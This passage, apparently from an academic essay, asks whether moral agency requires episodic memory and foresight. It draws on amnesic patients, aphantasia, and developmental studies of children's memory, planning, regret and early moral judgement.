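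Gerrans and Kennett cite a real patient, known as R.B., who lacked this sense of ownership after a car hit him while he was riding his bicycle in 2002. Klein and Nichols (2012) report in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* that he could recall particular incidents from his earlier life, including where and when they took place, but didn't feel that the memories belonged to him. He also couldn't remember the events of several days before and after the accident, had trouble concentrating and had mild difficulty with language. He wasn't taking painkillers when the researchers tested him.

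One of these memories was of studying with friends in a residence hall lounge. He could see the scene and himself walking into the room, but he said it felt like "something I didn't experience". He compared it to imagining an experience somebody else had described to him.

Klein and Nichols conclude that a normal memory has two components, the scene and the sense of "mineness". Thomas Reid thought it contradictory to remember an event without being convinced that one existed at the time. Some psychologists make the weaker claim that the two components always occur together in human memory, much as people can't help seeing the hollow side of a mask as a face bulging outwards. If Klein and Nichols are right about R.B., both views are wrong.

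Gerrans and Kennett use R.B.'s case to show how subtle the sense of ownership is. They think people usually notice it only when it is gone, as with the sense of familiarity. That sense is missing in Capgras delusion, in which someone sees a close relative and believes that an impostor has taken the relative's place. They also acknowledge that R.B. doesn't fit the earliest accounts of autonoetic awareness, which didn't allow for intact episodic memory without that awareness.

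R.B.'s case is important evidence that a person can picture a past event without feeling that the memory is his own. But it would support a claim about agency only if he had also been worse at acting on moral reasons while his memories felt alien, and a description of how a memory feels can't establish that. He knew that he was the person in the lounge. He was even puzzled that the memory didn't feel like his, and he would hardly have been puzzled if he had believed it was someone else's. If a friend in that lounge had lent him money, he could apparently have worked out that he owed it.

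Philosophers also disagree about how to describe his memories. In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache points out that Klein and Nichols take the word "ownership" from R.B. without analysing it, and write as though his memories were otherwise ordinary, which she finds implausible. R.B.'s own comparison gives her doubt some support, because imagining a scene from someone else's description probably differs from remembering it in more than one way. A reply, *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016), blames her reading partly on unfamiliarity with the clinical literature, and says that R.B.'s loss was temporary. *The Experience of Ownership in Memory* (2019) defends the feeling of mineness but counts R.B. as the only relatively clear case of disowned memory, and one case is very little evidence for a general claim about what moral agents need.

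Klein and Nichols discuss another patient, D.B., who raises a different problem for the contrast between feeling one's past and merely knowing about it. After a cardiac arrest, D.B. couldn't recall a single event from his life, didn't realise he had a past, and couldn't imagine what he might experience in the future, but he knew what sort of person he was. Other people with severe amnesia can also describe their own characters accurately, and research suggests that this knowledge is separate from knowledge of other facts about oneself and of other people's characters, even those of close family. Klein and Nichols suggest that knowing their own character may give people a sense of continuing as the same person when they can't remember their lives.

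Gerrans and Kennett worry about a person who knows only things about herself that somebody else could also know. Knowledge of one's own character may be somewhat different, although it doesn't involve reliving the past. The judge in Malaysia can't remember deciding to divorce, but if she knows that she never does such things lightly, she has a reason to trust her decision, and a stranger wouldn't have that reason in the same way. D.B.'s case shows the limits of such knowledge, since it didn't make him aware that he had a past.

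### People who have never relived their past

R.B. and K.C. had decades of ordinary memory before their accidents, but some healthy people have never had it. In *Severely deficient autobiographical memory (SDAM) in healthy adults* (2015), Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and colleagues described three adults who had never been able to recollect events vividly from a first-person perspective. Their brain recordings lacked the usual signs of recollection, which supported their reports. They also did badly on tests that required recalling visual detail. But they learned and remembered normally when they didn't have to recollect an episode, and they functioned normally in everyday life.

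These three people are a more serious problem for Gerrans and Kennett than K.C. is. They had no known brain injury and didn't depend on carers to remind them of everything. They also grew up with the condition, so they can't be relying on moral habits formed with the help of vivid memories. If a moral agent has to relive her past, it is surprising that nobody noticed during their childhood, work and family life that they were not full moral agents.

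Gerrans and Kennett can reply that a severely deficient memory may still supply some of the subtle sense of ownership they care about. A woman might know that she got married, be unable to picture any of it, and still have a faint sense that it was *her* wedding. But they would then need a way to detect this sense other than by observing that she is a competent agent, or no competent person could ever be a counterexample to their theory. Researchers could start by asking her, as they did with R.B., though people who have never had a vivid memory may not know what to compare theirs with.

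Functioning normally in everyday life is also only indirect evidence about morality. Palombo, Levine and colleagues were studying memory, not whether the three people kept their promises or felt guilty when they broke them.

People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, provide evidence about imagery in particular. Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the term in a 2015 paper about 21 people who had lacked visual imagery all their lives, though many of them still saw images in dreams. Aphantasia often occurs with poor autobiographical memory, but the two are distinct. It doesn't prevent people from making long, complicated plans. Ed Catmull, who has aphantasia, helped found the animation studio Pixar and ran it for years.

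Aphantasia, the inability to form mental images or a severe difficulty in doing so, does affect foresight. In *Memories with a blind mind* (2022), Alexei Dawes and colleagues asked people with and without aphantasia to describe past events and possible future ones. People with aphantasia gave fewer episodic details about both, and the difference was greatest for new events in the future. Most of the missing details were visual, but people with aphantasia could still describe what might happen.

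People with aphantasia may also have weaker emotional responses to imagined events. Marcus Wicken, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson reported in 2021 that most people's skin conductance rose as they read a frightening story, but that it stayed almost flat in people with aphantasia. Frightening photographs affected both groups. This is a problem for dynamic evaluation. If people must attach feelings to imagined futures to be full agents, and people with aphantasia get much less feeling from what they imagine, they should be noticeably impaired as agents, but ordinary experience gives little sign that they are.

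The evidence isn't decisive, because sweaty skin is only one sign of emotion, and reading about a stranger's danger is different from making a decision about one's own life. A father with aphantasia might be unable to picture his daughter in hospital but feel sick at the words "your daughter is in hospital". In a sense he would be feeling the future, and he could use that feeling to decide how fast to drive. So aphantasia is strong evidence that agents don't need visual imagery, but weaker evidence that they don't need emotion.

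### What imagining adds for people who can do it

Imagining an event changes what most people are willing to do. In 2014 Brendan Gaesser and Daniel Schacter published three experiments in which people read about someone in trouble. Participants were more willing to help if they had first imagined helping that person, or remembered helping someone in a related situation, than if they had done other tasks. The more vividly they imagined or remembered the event, the more willing they tended to be.

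Gaesser, Kerri Keeler and Liane Young found the effect again in three experiments published in 2018. Changing how people imagined the place where they would help was enough to change their willingness to help. Imagining also increased some actual helping, which matters because people who say they would help a stranger often don't.

A 2017 experiment by Gaesser, Dodds and Schacter is closer to the question of feeling and knowing. Older adults were more willing to help after imagining helping than after an unrelated task, but no more willing than after thinking about helping in general terms, without imagining a particular event. At least in this experiment, the idea of helping seems to have increased their willingness about as much as imagining a scene did.

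The results give some support to the view that mental time travel helps people behave well, but they can't show that it is necessary. People in the control groups also understood that someone needed help, and many of them were presumably willing to give it.

The experiments can't refute Gerrans and Kennett either, because their claim is about having the capacity for mental time travel, and everyone in the control groups had it, even though they weren't asked to use it. To find out whether moral agents need this capacity, researchers have to study people who lack it. Fowler and Gaesser (2020), in *Episodic Inputs to Moral Cognition*, argue that any complete account of moral thinking must include episodic memory and imagination, but they say that research on how these affect moral judgement has only just begun.

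Imagining doesn't always make people kinder. A person can use mental time travel as skilfully to imagine revenge as to imagine an apology. *Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) reports that in other experiments, people who imagined harming someone became more likely to do it. If so, imagining an act may simply make it easier to choose, whether it is good or bad.

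Imagery also affects judgements about harm. In *You see, the ends don't justify the means*, Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene (2012) presented people with dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People who were better at a visual memory task than at a verbal one were more likely to reject the sacrifice. A distracting visual task made people more willing to accept it, while a verbal one did not. Amit and Greene suggest this is because people tend to picture the one victim more than the people who would survive.

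On that explanation, people with aphantasia should accept more sacrifices than other people do. To explain why their patients rejected so many, McCormick and colleagues proposed that people overcome their revulsion by picturing the survivors. That suggests people with aphantasia should accept fewer. Comparing people with and without aphantasia on such dilemmas would be a good test of the two explanations.

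In all these experiments, the researchers told people what to think about. Messina and colleagues instead measured how often morality comes up unprompted. In three studies, they collected people's descriptions of remembered events and imagined future ones, and coders judged whether each involved something morally right or wrong, such as caring for someone or cheating.

| Participants and method | Memories with moral content | Imagined futures with moral content | Effect size (*d*) |
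|---|---|---|---|
| 494 people online, asked for events from set periods | 21.7% | 15.0% | 0.25 |
| 394 people online, given cue words such as "hammer" | 21.8% | 16.4% | 0.20 |
| 21 psychology students keeping diaries | 22.8% | 14.8% | 0.75 |

The effect size is the average difference between a person's memories and imagined futures, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effect size is much larger in the diary study, but the percentages are similar in all three studies. The students each reported 20 memories and 20 future events, while the online participants reported only four of each, so chance had less influence on each student's result.

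The moral difference between past and future is therefore consistent but modest. Some of it could come from the way people describe events. Someone who says "I'll pick the children up on Saturday" may be keeping a promise, but a coder who doesn't know about the promise might see no moral content in the statement. People know how remembered events turned out, which makes it easier to say that somebody behaved well or badly.

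People also imagined themselves behaving better than they remembered behaving. In the study with cue words, 93% of the moral events people imagined in their future were about doing something right, compared with 61% of the moral events they remembered. Participants rated the memories higher for guilt and shame, and the imagined events higher for pride.

This is awkward for a theory that treats memory and foresight as one ability with one moral function. On Gerrans and Kennett's account, foresight should help people resist temptation, which sometimes requires them to imagine giving in. A man who gets violent when he drinks needs to picture himself in a police cell, because picturing himself drinking lemonade wouldn't warn him of much. In the two online studies, people almost never imagined themselves doing wrong. The students did so a little more often in their diaries, where wrongdoing made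 up 11% of the moral events they imagined in their futures, but that was only seven events among 21 people.

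## When children come to remember their past and plan for their future

Young children might show whether people need mental time travel to become moral agents, which K.C. and H.M. can't. The test is whether children make moral judgements before they can remember their past and plan for their future, but psychologists disagree about when children begin to remember and plan.

A three-year-old can't tell an experimenter whether a memory feels like her own, so psychologists have to rely on what young children say about particular days and what they do to prepare for later. Either can mislead. A child may remember going to the zoo but not know which day "yesterday" was. She may also pack a raincoat because she associates raincoats with rain, without imagining herself getting wet.

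### Yesterday and tomorrow

In *Recalling yesterday and predicting tomorrow*, Busby Grant and Suddendorf (2005) asked children aged three, four and five to name something they had done yesterday and something they would do tomorrow. Only a minority of the three-year-olds gave appropriate answers, but most of the older children did. Because answers about both days improved at the same ages, the researchers concluded that memory and foresight emerge together between three and five.

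A parent usually decides which answers are right. Moffett, Moll and FitzGibbon (2017), in *Future Planning in Preschool Children*, put similar questions to 96 four- and five-year-olds. The children said "I don't know" to a quarter of them, and parents rejected another 13% of the answers. A parent can confirm that a child went swimming yesterday, but can only say that swimming tomorrow is likely. A child who says she'll have breakfast tomorrow will nearly always be right, but she can answer from semantic memory, because she only needs to know what usually happens in the morning.

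A three-year-old might also fail the question just because it contains the word "yesterday". Busby Grant and Suddendorf surveyed 93 parents for *Production of temporal terms by 3-, 4-, and 5-year-old children* and found that many children say the word from a young age but learn to use it correctly only gradually.

Maheshwari and Barner (2026) tested this possibility with 121 three- and four-year-olds. In one task, a child played with red toys one day and yellow toys the next, while blue toys stayed unused. On the second day the experimenter asked for the toy "from yesterday" and the toy "for tomorrow". Even three-year-olds understood the two words in this task. They did worse when asked the same questions about a story character who played with a different toy each day, and some four-year-olds found the story hard too.

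Earlier researchers may therefore have underestimated three-year-olds by testing them on invented events. However, a child can pass the toy task without imagining tomorrow. She only needs to know that "yesterday" goes with toys she has already used and "tomorrow" with toys she hasn't, and to recognise which are which.

### The spoon test

To get around the limits of language, Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian tale. *Children's mental time travel into the future* (Ayson and Atance, 2024) quotes his version. A girl dreams that she is at a party where the guests are eating chocolate pudding, her favourite, but she can't have any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. Bringing the spoon shows that she has thought about the future, without anyone having to ask her about it.

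Psychologists turned the story into experiments in which a child meets a problem in one room, spends some time in another, and then chooses something to take back to the first. Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen published an influential set of these experiments in 2011, with 170 children aged three and four. Nearly all the children chose the right solution when they could choose immediately. After 15 minutes in the second room, only the four-year-olds did better than chance. In one experiment, 58.3% of them chose correctly, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

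Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013), in *Foresight beyond the very next event*, made the test harder. Suppose Marco's daughter Lucia, who has just turned four, takes part. In a room with a poster of a chicken on the wall, she feeds plastic strawberries to a toy tiger. Then she meets Ellie the elephant, who likes bananas, but there are none. Lucia goes to another room and plays unrelated games for 15 minutes. The experimenter shows her a sand-timer and a bucket, and explains that when the sand runs out, in about five minutes, they will take the bucket back to the chicken room. Lucia has to repeat this to show that she understands. Then she sees a tray with a banana and five other plastic foods and may put one in the bucket.

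If Lucia solves this by mental time travel, she remembers that Ellie had nothing to eat, although nobody has mentioned Ellie since. She imagines being back in the chicken room with a hungry elephant, and realizes that the banana would help and the grapes wouldn't. She also has to act now, by putting the banana in a bucket and leaving it there.

Of the 24 four-year-olds, half chose correctly after the delay, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. With no delay, 91.7% were right. Some children did a version with a locked box and six keys instead of the puppet, which was about equally hard. When the experimenter asked for reasons, a quarter of the children mentioned how the item would be useful later, and all of that quarter had chosen correctly. The rest did not do significantly better than chance. So some four-year-olds clearly can prepare for a later event, but saying that "children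 pass at four" greatly oversimplifies the result.

Lucia could also choose the banana by association, without remembering Ellie's problem or imagining the chicken room. The experimenter made a fuss about bananas, so the banana might catch Lucia's attention when she sees the tray and feel like the right thing to take.

The University of St Andrews paper *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?* describes an experiment that tested whether children choose an object because they foresee needing it or because they associate it with a past reward. Children learned to work two vending machines, one with a triangular token and the other with a square one. The researchers took the triangle machine away and later offered each child a triangle, a square and another shape. Most children aged five to seven took the square, the only token they could still use. Four-year-olds were just as likely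 to take the triangle, which had brought them a prize before but was now useless.

This seriously challenges the earlier results, though four-year-olds have since done better on a test with a similar aim. In *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function*, Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) taught 87 children to get a sticker out of one device with a pencil and out of another with a paperclip. Later they showed each child one of the devices, took the child elsewhere for two or five minutes, and then offered both tools. Both tools had earned the child stickers, so neither was more attractive in general. Over two trials, three-year-olds scored an average of 1.10, four-year-olds 1.50 and five-year-olds 1.48, compared with the 1 expected from guessing.

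Miller and colleagues point out that their delays were short. Association could also still help, because the children had learned which device the pencil goes with and which the paperclip goes with, and seeing a device could make its tool stand out a few minutes later. Four-year-olds may be able to plan but be easily distracted by something that used to work, as adults sometimes are.

### What else the spoon test could measure

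Three-year-olds usually succeed when they can choose at once, so they understand the problem but may later forget it. *Assessing the role of memory in preschoolers' performance on episodic foresight tasks* describes four two-room tasks in which researchers also asked 48 children aged three to five what the problem had been. Older children chose and remembered better, but age made no significant difference to their choices once the researchers controlled for memory. This suggests that the spoon test mainly measures memory, which would keep it relevant to claims about mental time travel but make it a weaker measure of foresight.

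General knowledge may also explain a correct choice, because a child who knows that keys open locks can choose a key without reliving or imagining anything. Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen made general knowledge less useful by offering several keys of different shapes, so that children had to recall the shape of a keyhole they had seen once. James Russell and colleagues had children play table football from one side and then choose equipment for playing from the other side, which they hadn't yet tried. The researchers reasoned that children would need to imagine the game from the new position. But as Redshaw and Suddendorf pointed out, the children could see the table when they chose, so they could work out the answer by looking.

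A child choosing from a tray only has to recognise the answer, but Moffett and colleagues made children produce it. Each child played a game of finding pictures as the experimenter named them, and one picture, say of a ball, was missing. Back in a room with paper and crayons, the experimenter asked if she wanted to pack anything. Four- and five-year-olds who had been missing a picture drew that object more often than children who had found all the pictures. Simply thinking about the ball can't easily explain this, because the children who found every picture had also just heard about the ball and had handled its picture.

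But even Moffett's children had a prompt, whereas the girl in Tulving's story fetched the spoon without being asked. Ayson and Atance therefore asked ten mothers to record what 12 children said and did about the future, unprompted, over a week. They counted 215 instances. In one, a child asked whether they could take in the next homeless cat they saw. Only 11 were actions, such as collecting toys for a car journey. Ayson and Atance suggest that young children mostly talk to their parents about the future because they have little control over it themselves.

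*Elements of episodic memory*, the introduction to the journal issue that included the diary study, concludes that children already show sophisticated future thinking by age three. The diaries suggest that laboratory tests miss something, but the sample included only three children of that age, two of them siblings, and their mothers chose what to record. The same introduction describes a memory test borrowed from animal research, in which a child must combine what happened, where and when. Passing also requires general knowledge and decision-making skills, so a child who fails may still have remembered the event.

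### Choosing for a thirst that will pass

In the spoon test, nothing the child wants now conflicts with what she will need later. Moral agents often face conflicts of this kind, as Ines does when she has to choose between the concert ticket and keeping her promise, so a test that includes such a conflict is more relevant to Gerrans and Kennett's account.

In *My future self* (2005), Atance and Meltzoff showed 108 children aged three to five pictures of scenes that might make them cold, hungry or thirsty, and asked them to choose something to bring. Even three-year-olds mostly chose sensibly, for example a raincoat for a trip to a waterfall. But the children were comfortable when they chose. In *Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future* (2006), Atance and Meltzoff gave half of another 48 children salty pretzels to eat during a story. They then asked some of the children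 whether they would like pretzels or water now, and asked others to pretend they were coming back tomorrow to play marbles and say which they would like then.

| What the children had eaten | Time they were choosing for | Chose pretzels | Chose water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Now | 10 | 2 |
| Nothing | Tomorrow | 10 | 2 |
| Pretzels | Now | 3 | 9 |
| Pretzels | Tomorrow | 1 | 11 |

The thirsty children chose as if they would still be thirsty the next day. Atance and Meltzoff found no marked improvement from three to five. They tested only four children of each age in each condition, so they could easily have missed one, but Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) report in *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* that studies of children from three to 13 also show no improvement with age. One of these studies rules out the explanation that the children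 had just had enough pretzels, because they wanted pretzels for tomorrow again soon after drinking some water.

Adults also seem to project their present state onto the future. For instance, hungry shoppers buy more food than shoppers who have eaten. Pretzel studies provide weaker evidence. An earlier study found that only 21% of adults who had eaten pretzels wanted them the next day. But when Mazachowsky and colleagues tested 198 students, 20% of those who had eaten pretzels chose them for the next day, compared with 21% of those who hadn't. These students mostly preferred water anyway, so their choices don't show that thirst misled them.

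The pretzel task may not measure whether a child can imagine tomorrow. Many of the children who answered questions about "tomorrow" correctly still chose water. They knew that tomorrow was a different day but didn't allow for feeling different then. This raises a concern about the view that people need to "feel the future" to act well, because the feelings they rely on may be their present ones.

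### Preparing for two possible outcomes

Ines's promise concerned a single Saturday, but sensible planners also prepare for more than one possible outcome. In 2016 Redshaw and Suddendorf tested a simple form of this with 90 children and a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An item dropped in at the top could come out of either opening at the bottom, so a child who understands that both outcomes are possible should put a hand under each opening. On the first trial, none of the two-year-olds, the youngest group, covered both openings, while most of the four-year-olds did. Eight chimpanzees and orangutans typically covered just one opening, and those that sometimes covered both went back to covering one.

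The task needs little language, and Redshaw and colleagues later gave it to nearly 200 children in an Australian city, an Indigenous Australian community and a community of South African Bushmen. In each place, some three-year-olds covered both openings, and most of the oldest children did so on every trial. These results suggest that the ability doesn't depend on a Western upbringing, but they don't show whether the same is true of memory or of planning over days.

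Brian Leahy and Susan Carey have proposed that younger children imagine one outcome and treat it as what will happen. On that view, a two-year-old puts one hand under the left opening because she expects the item to come out there. Esra Nur Turan-Küçük and Melissa Kibbe argued in 2024 that three-year-olds have more trouble representing possible plans than possible events, so a child might know that the item could go either way and still not think of using both hands. There is also a simpler explanation for success, which is that children might follow the rule "cover every hole" without thinking about alternative futures. Many children succeed on the first trial, so they can't have learned this rule during the experiment, but they could have already known it.

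The forked tube tests whether a child can think about what might happen, which is one component of foresight. It doesn't test mental time travel in the strict sense, because the item falls within a second or so and the child needn't remember anything about her own past.

### Childhood amnesia

Most adults remember nothing from before they were about three, and only scattered events from the next few years. Psychologists call this childhood amnesia. It doesn't show that very young children lack episodic memory, since an adult who can't remember her second birthday might still have remembered it a week later.

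Patricia Bauer and Marina Larkina recorded three-year-olds talking with a parent about recent events, then interviewed each child again at an age between five and nine. Children who were five, six or seven at the second interview remembered 60% or more of the events, while those who were eight or nine remembered fewer than 40%. So three-year-olds can remember particular events, and many keep these memories for years, but they lose most of them by the end of primary school.

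Memory of some kind begins much earlier. In 2025 Tristan Yates, Nicholas Turk-Browne and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 infants, aged four months to two years, as they looked at new pictures. When an infant's hippocampus was more active as it first saw a picture, the infant tended to look longer at that picture later, when it appeared beside a new one. The effect was clearest in infants older than one. This indicates that the infant hippocampus can store individual experiences, and that adults may be unable to remember infancy partly because they can't retrieve the memories they stored then. But looking longer at a familiar picture doesn't show that an infant can relive the moment of first seeing it.

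Childhood amnesia ends at different ages in different groups. Shelley MacDonald, Harlene Hayne and a colleague reported in 2000 that among adults in New Zealand, the earliest memories dated on average from before age three for Māori, about three and a half for people of European descent, and nearly five for people of Asian descent. Brains presumably mature at much the same rate in all three groups. A common explanation is that families differ in how often and how fully they talk with small children about the past, although people may also differ in how they date early memories or which ones they think worth reporting.

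### Keeping up with the present, or thinking about time

Remembering something from last week is different from understanding that last week came before today. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack base an account of development on this difference. In *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time* (2019), they illustrate it with a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. The dog might believe that it buried a bone there in the past and that buried bones stay where they are. A simpler explanation is that it might have added "there is a bone there" to its picture of the world when it buried the bone, and kept that belief ever since. In that case, the dog has no thoughts about the past. Its picture covers only the present, and it changes the picture when something new happens.

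Hoerl and McCormack call this *temporal updating*. *Temporal reasoning* is the ability to think about other times as well, and to work out how things must be now from what happened and in what order. They think animals and human infants only update, and that children become able to reason about time at about four or five.

On their account, there is another way to pass the spoon test. In the chicken room, Lucia may come to believe that Ellie needs a banana. She still believes it 15 minutes later, just as the dog keeps its belief about its bone, so when she sees a banana she takes it. She has to understand that she is going back, but she needn't think of Ellie's hunger as something in the past.

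Updating should fail when a child can't work out how things now stand from the order in which she learns about events. McCormack and Hoerl tested this in 2005 with a box that had two buttons. Each button made a different toy appear in a window, so the toy in the window depended on which button somebody had pressed last. In a simple version, children watched the buttons being pressed but couldn't see the window. Three-year-olds could name the toy, since they could change their minds after each press. When children had to work out the order afterwards, four-year-olds failed, and five-year-olds succeeded only in some versions.

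Some critics think Hoerl and McCormack underestimate animals and babies. Pan and Carruthers point out that hummingbirds time their visits to a flower according to how quickly it refills, and they explain this by saying that the birds in some way represent how long refilling takes. Hoerl and McCormack reply that an internal timer could switch a bird's belief from "empty" to "full" without the bird thinking about when it last fed. Hamamouche objects that infants are good at telling short durations from long ones. Hoerl and McCormack accept this but deny that it amounts to thinking about time. An infant can react to the length of a sound, much as she reacts to its loudness, without placing it before or after anything else.

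These answers work, but they make the theory hard to refute, because an elaborate enough system of timers and present-tense beliefs might imitate almost any behaviour of an animal or a baby. Hoerl and McCormack themselves say that the theory also needs a stage between its two systems. They think children of two and three can represent events and short sequences, and treat some events as already fixed and others as still open, but can't yet place them on a single timeline. That fits three-year-olds who know which toys are from yesterday but can't follow a story about somebody else's week.

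How children acquire the timeline is more speculative. Hoerl and McCormack suspect they learn it in conversation, because when a parent says "remember, we had the old car then", parent and child both attend to a time that has left no trace in front of them. The New Zealand findings about early memories are at least compatible with this.

Reasoning about time is different from mental time travel. K.C. could still reason about time, although he couldn't relive any of his past. Three-year-olds may have some real memories of events but no timeline to put them on. If so, each ability can exist without the other.

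Hoerl and McCormack agree with Johannes Mahr that people must be able to reason about time to take full part in promising. Somebody who promises accepts that other people will later be entitled to refer back to that moment and complain. A child who only updates her picture of the present could say "I promise" and even do what she said, but she wouldn't understand that others could later hold her to it, whereas the Ines who relies on her diary would.

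### After the age of five

Most of the research concerns children between three and five, but several relevant abilities, including regret, appear later. According to Hoerl and McCormack, people who regret a choice understand that things could have gone differently at a particular moment in the past. To test for regret, psychologists let children choose one of two boxes and then reveal a better prize in the other. Eimear O'Connor, McCormack and Aidan Feeney found that children typically begin to feel worse about their choice at six or seven. Eva Rafetseder and Josef Perner, who wanted to be sure that the children were comparing what happened with what would have happened, put the age nearer nine. In another study by O'Connor and colleagues, children who had felt regret were more likely to choose differently the next day. Whether regret also improves how children treat other people is a question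 for research on moral development.

Children learn to plan for their own forgetfulness even later. Redshaw, Sam Gilbert and colleagues gave 63 children aged about seven to 13 a computer game in which they had to remember to do certain things later. Children of all ages predicted that they would do worse when there was more to remember, but only the older ones set more reminders when they expected to forget. A moral agent with a poor memory could make up for much of it by keeping a diary, but only if she thinks to write things down.

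Memory and imagination also become richer. Chloe Gott and Suncica Lah found that adolescents of 14 to 16 described both past and possible future events in more detail than children of eight to ten, though adolescents also speak more fluently, which could account for part of the difference. Mazachowsky and colleagues cite a study of people across the lifespan in which foresight peaked at about 21 and then declined, but a person doesn't need that much foresight to keep a promise.

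### Why there is no single age

The approximate ages below are for groups. Individual children may be a year or more ahead or behind.

| What the child can do | Approximate age | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Remember particular events and talk about them | 3, with simpler memory much earlier | Talking about an event may not involve reliving it |
| Use "yesterday" and "tomorrow" for her own life | 3 | She may only be sorting old from new |
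| Prepare for two immediate outcomes | Some at 3, most at 4 | A simple rule would also work |
| Choose something for a problem she met 15 minutes ago | About half at 4 | Association, or better memory alone |
| Ignore a tempting item that used to work | 5 | She may plan earlier but get distracted |
| Work out the present from the order of past events | 5, in easier versions | Some versions are hard for other reasons |
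| Regret a choice when she sees the alternative | 6 or 7, perhaps 9 | Disappointment can look like regret |
| Set reminders because she expects to forget | Later primary school | Only one small study |
| Allow for a present thirst that will pass | No improvement from 3 to 13 | The choice may say little about foresight in general |

The ages differ partly because mental time travel draws on several abilities that mature separately, and each test requires a different mix of them. Memory and foresight seem to be related. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which children who did well on a test of one tended to do well on a test of the other, even allowing for age. But in their own experiment, performance on the planning task was unrelated to working memory, self-control and vocabulary, which also improve over these years. The age at which children are judged to have any one ability also depends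 on the standard used. Four-year-olds pass the spoon test if they only have to beat chance as a group, but not if most of them must reliably choose correctly.

The table contains almost nothing about the sense that an experience is one's own, which matters most in Gerrans and Kennett's recent work. The nearest thing to a behavioural test of it is delayed self-recognition. An experimenter secretly puts a sticker on a child's head, films her, and shows her the film a few minutes later. Lohse et al. (2014) report that children start to identify with their past selves at about four, when they reach up for the sticker. Younger children may recognise the child on the screen but leave the sticker where it is, as if what happened to her then had nothing to do with them now. But an older child who reaches for the sticker might simply have worked out that it must still be there, as K.C. presumably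 could have done if somebody had shown him such a film.

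## Whether moral capacities in childhood wait for memory and foresight

Lucia, who has just turned four, has about an even chance of choosing the banana for the hungry toy elephant. But for about a year she has been telling other children that hitting is wrong. If moral judgement requires mental time travel, she must already have been able to relive events and imagine future ones when she was three. On this view, a child could begin making moral judgements when she acquires mental time travel or later, but not before.

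A child who made moral judgments before being able to remember their past and imagine their future would count against every version of the claim that moral agency depends on mental time travel, except the weakest, that it merely helps. If the weakest version is true, children who remember and plan well should tend to behave better than others of the same age.

To test whether moral capacities wait for mental time travel, we need to know when mental time travel begins. Three-year-olds can talk about particular past events, but most children can't place events on a single timeline until they are four or five. A moral judgement at three is therefore a counterexample to the claim that morality requires mental time travel if mental time travel requires the timeline, but not if a few real memories are enough. A moral capacity that appears after memory doesn't necessarily depend on it, just as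 children usually walk before they read but don't need to walk in order to read.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies evaluate how others behave. The babies watched a character try to climb a steep hill. A "helper" pushed it up and a "hinderer" pushed it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds then reached for the helper. Babies also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

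*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. In the original show, the climber bounced after the helper got it to the top, and babies may like whichever character they saw when the bouncing happened. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) tested the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal, and concluded that the climber's gaze explained the babies' choices.

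Other researchers have had trouble getting the result at all. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate a similar experiment, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca and many collaborators (2024) tested 1,018 infants aged from five and a half to ten and a half months, in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw one character help the climber and another hinder it, 49.34% preferred the helper. The rest saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, and 55.85% of them preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage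 was significantly different from chance.

Infants may still prefer helpers in other ways. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that babies looked longer at a character who had helped in a scene with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and most of the failed replications used the hill or the box rather than the ball.

But even the original result would do little to settle whether moral agency requires mental time travel. A baby who prefers a helpful puppet may not think the other puppet did anything wrong, just as someone can prefer a cheerful neighbour to a gloomy one without blaming the gloomy one. Gerrans and Kennett deny that a momentary reaction is a moral judgement, so they could accept all these findings.

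### Wrong even without a rule

Three-year-olds are a more serious problem for the view that moral capacities wait for memory and foresight. In 1981 Judith Smetana asked 44 children, aged from two and a half to nearly five, about pictures of misbehaviour at nursery school. Some pictures showed a child hitting somebody or taking somebody's food, and others showed a child breaking a convention, such as sitting on the rug at story time. The children thought the harmful acts were more serious than the breaches of convention, and more often said such acts would be wrong even if the school had no rule against them. In a later study with Julie Braeges, Smetana found that children just over two didn't make this distinction, while those of about three and a half made it in several ways.

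A child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it is doing more than repeating the teacher's rule. She may only have noticed that people cry when somebody hits them but not when somebody sits in the wrong place. That is a good reason to think hitting is worse, and she can know as a general fact that hitting makes people cry without reliving any occasion when somebody hit her.

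Children take longer to give full weight to intentions. In a pair of stories that Jean Piaget published in 1932, one boy accidentally breaks 15 cups when he opens a door, and another breaks a single cup while trying to sneak some jam. Younger children often said that the boy who broke 15 was naughtier. Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported in 2013 that between the ages of four and eight, children increasingly condemn failed attempts to do harm and become more forgiving of accidents. The age at which this change appears depends on how the question is worded, because young children pay more attention to intentions when researchers ask about the person rather than the act.

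Children give more weight to intention as they grow, and this probably has more to do with understanding other minds than with remembering their own past. In 2011 Melanie Killen and colleagues told 162 children aged about three to seven a story about a child who throws away a paper bag without knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Those who understood the child's mistaken belief were less likely to think that the child had meant harm. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that K.C. could infer other people's thoughts and feelings without difficulty, so people can evidently keep this understanding after they lose episodic memory.

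### Promises and guilt

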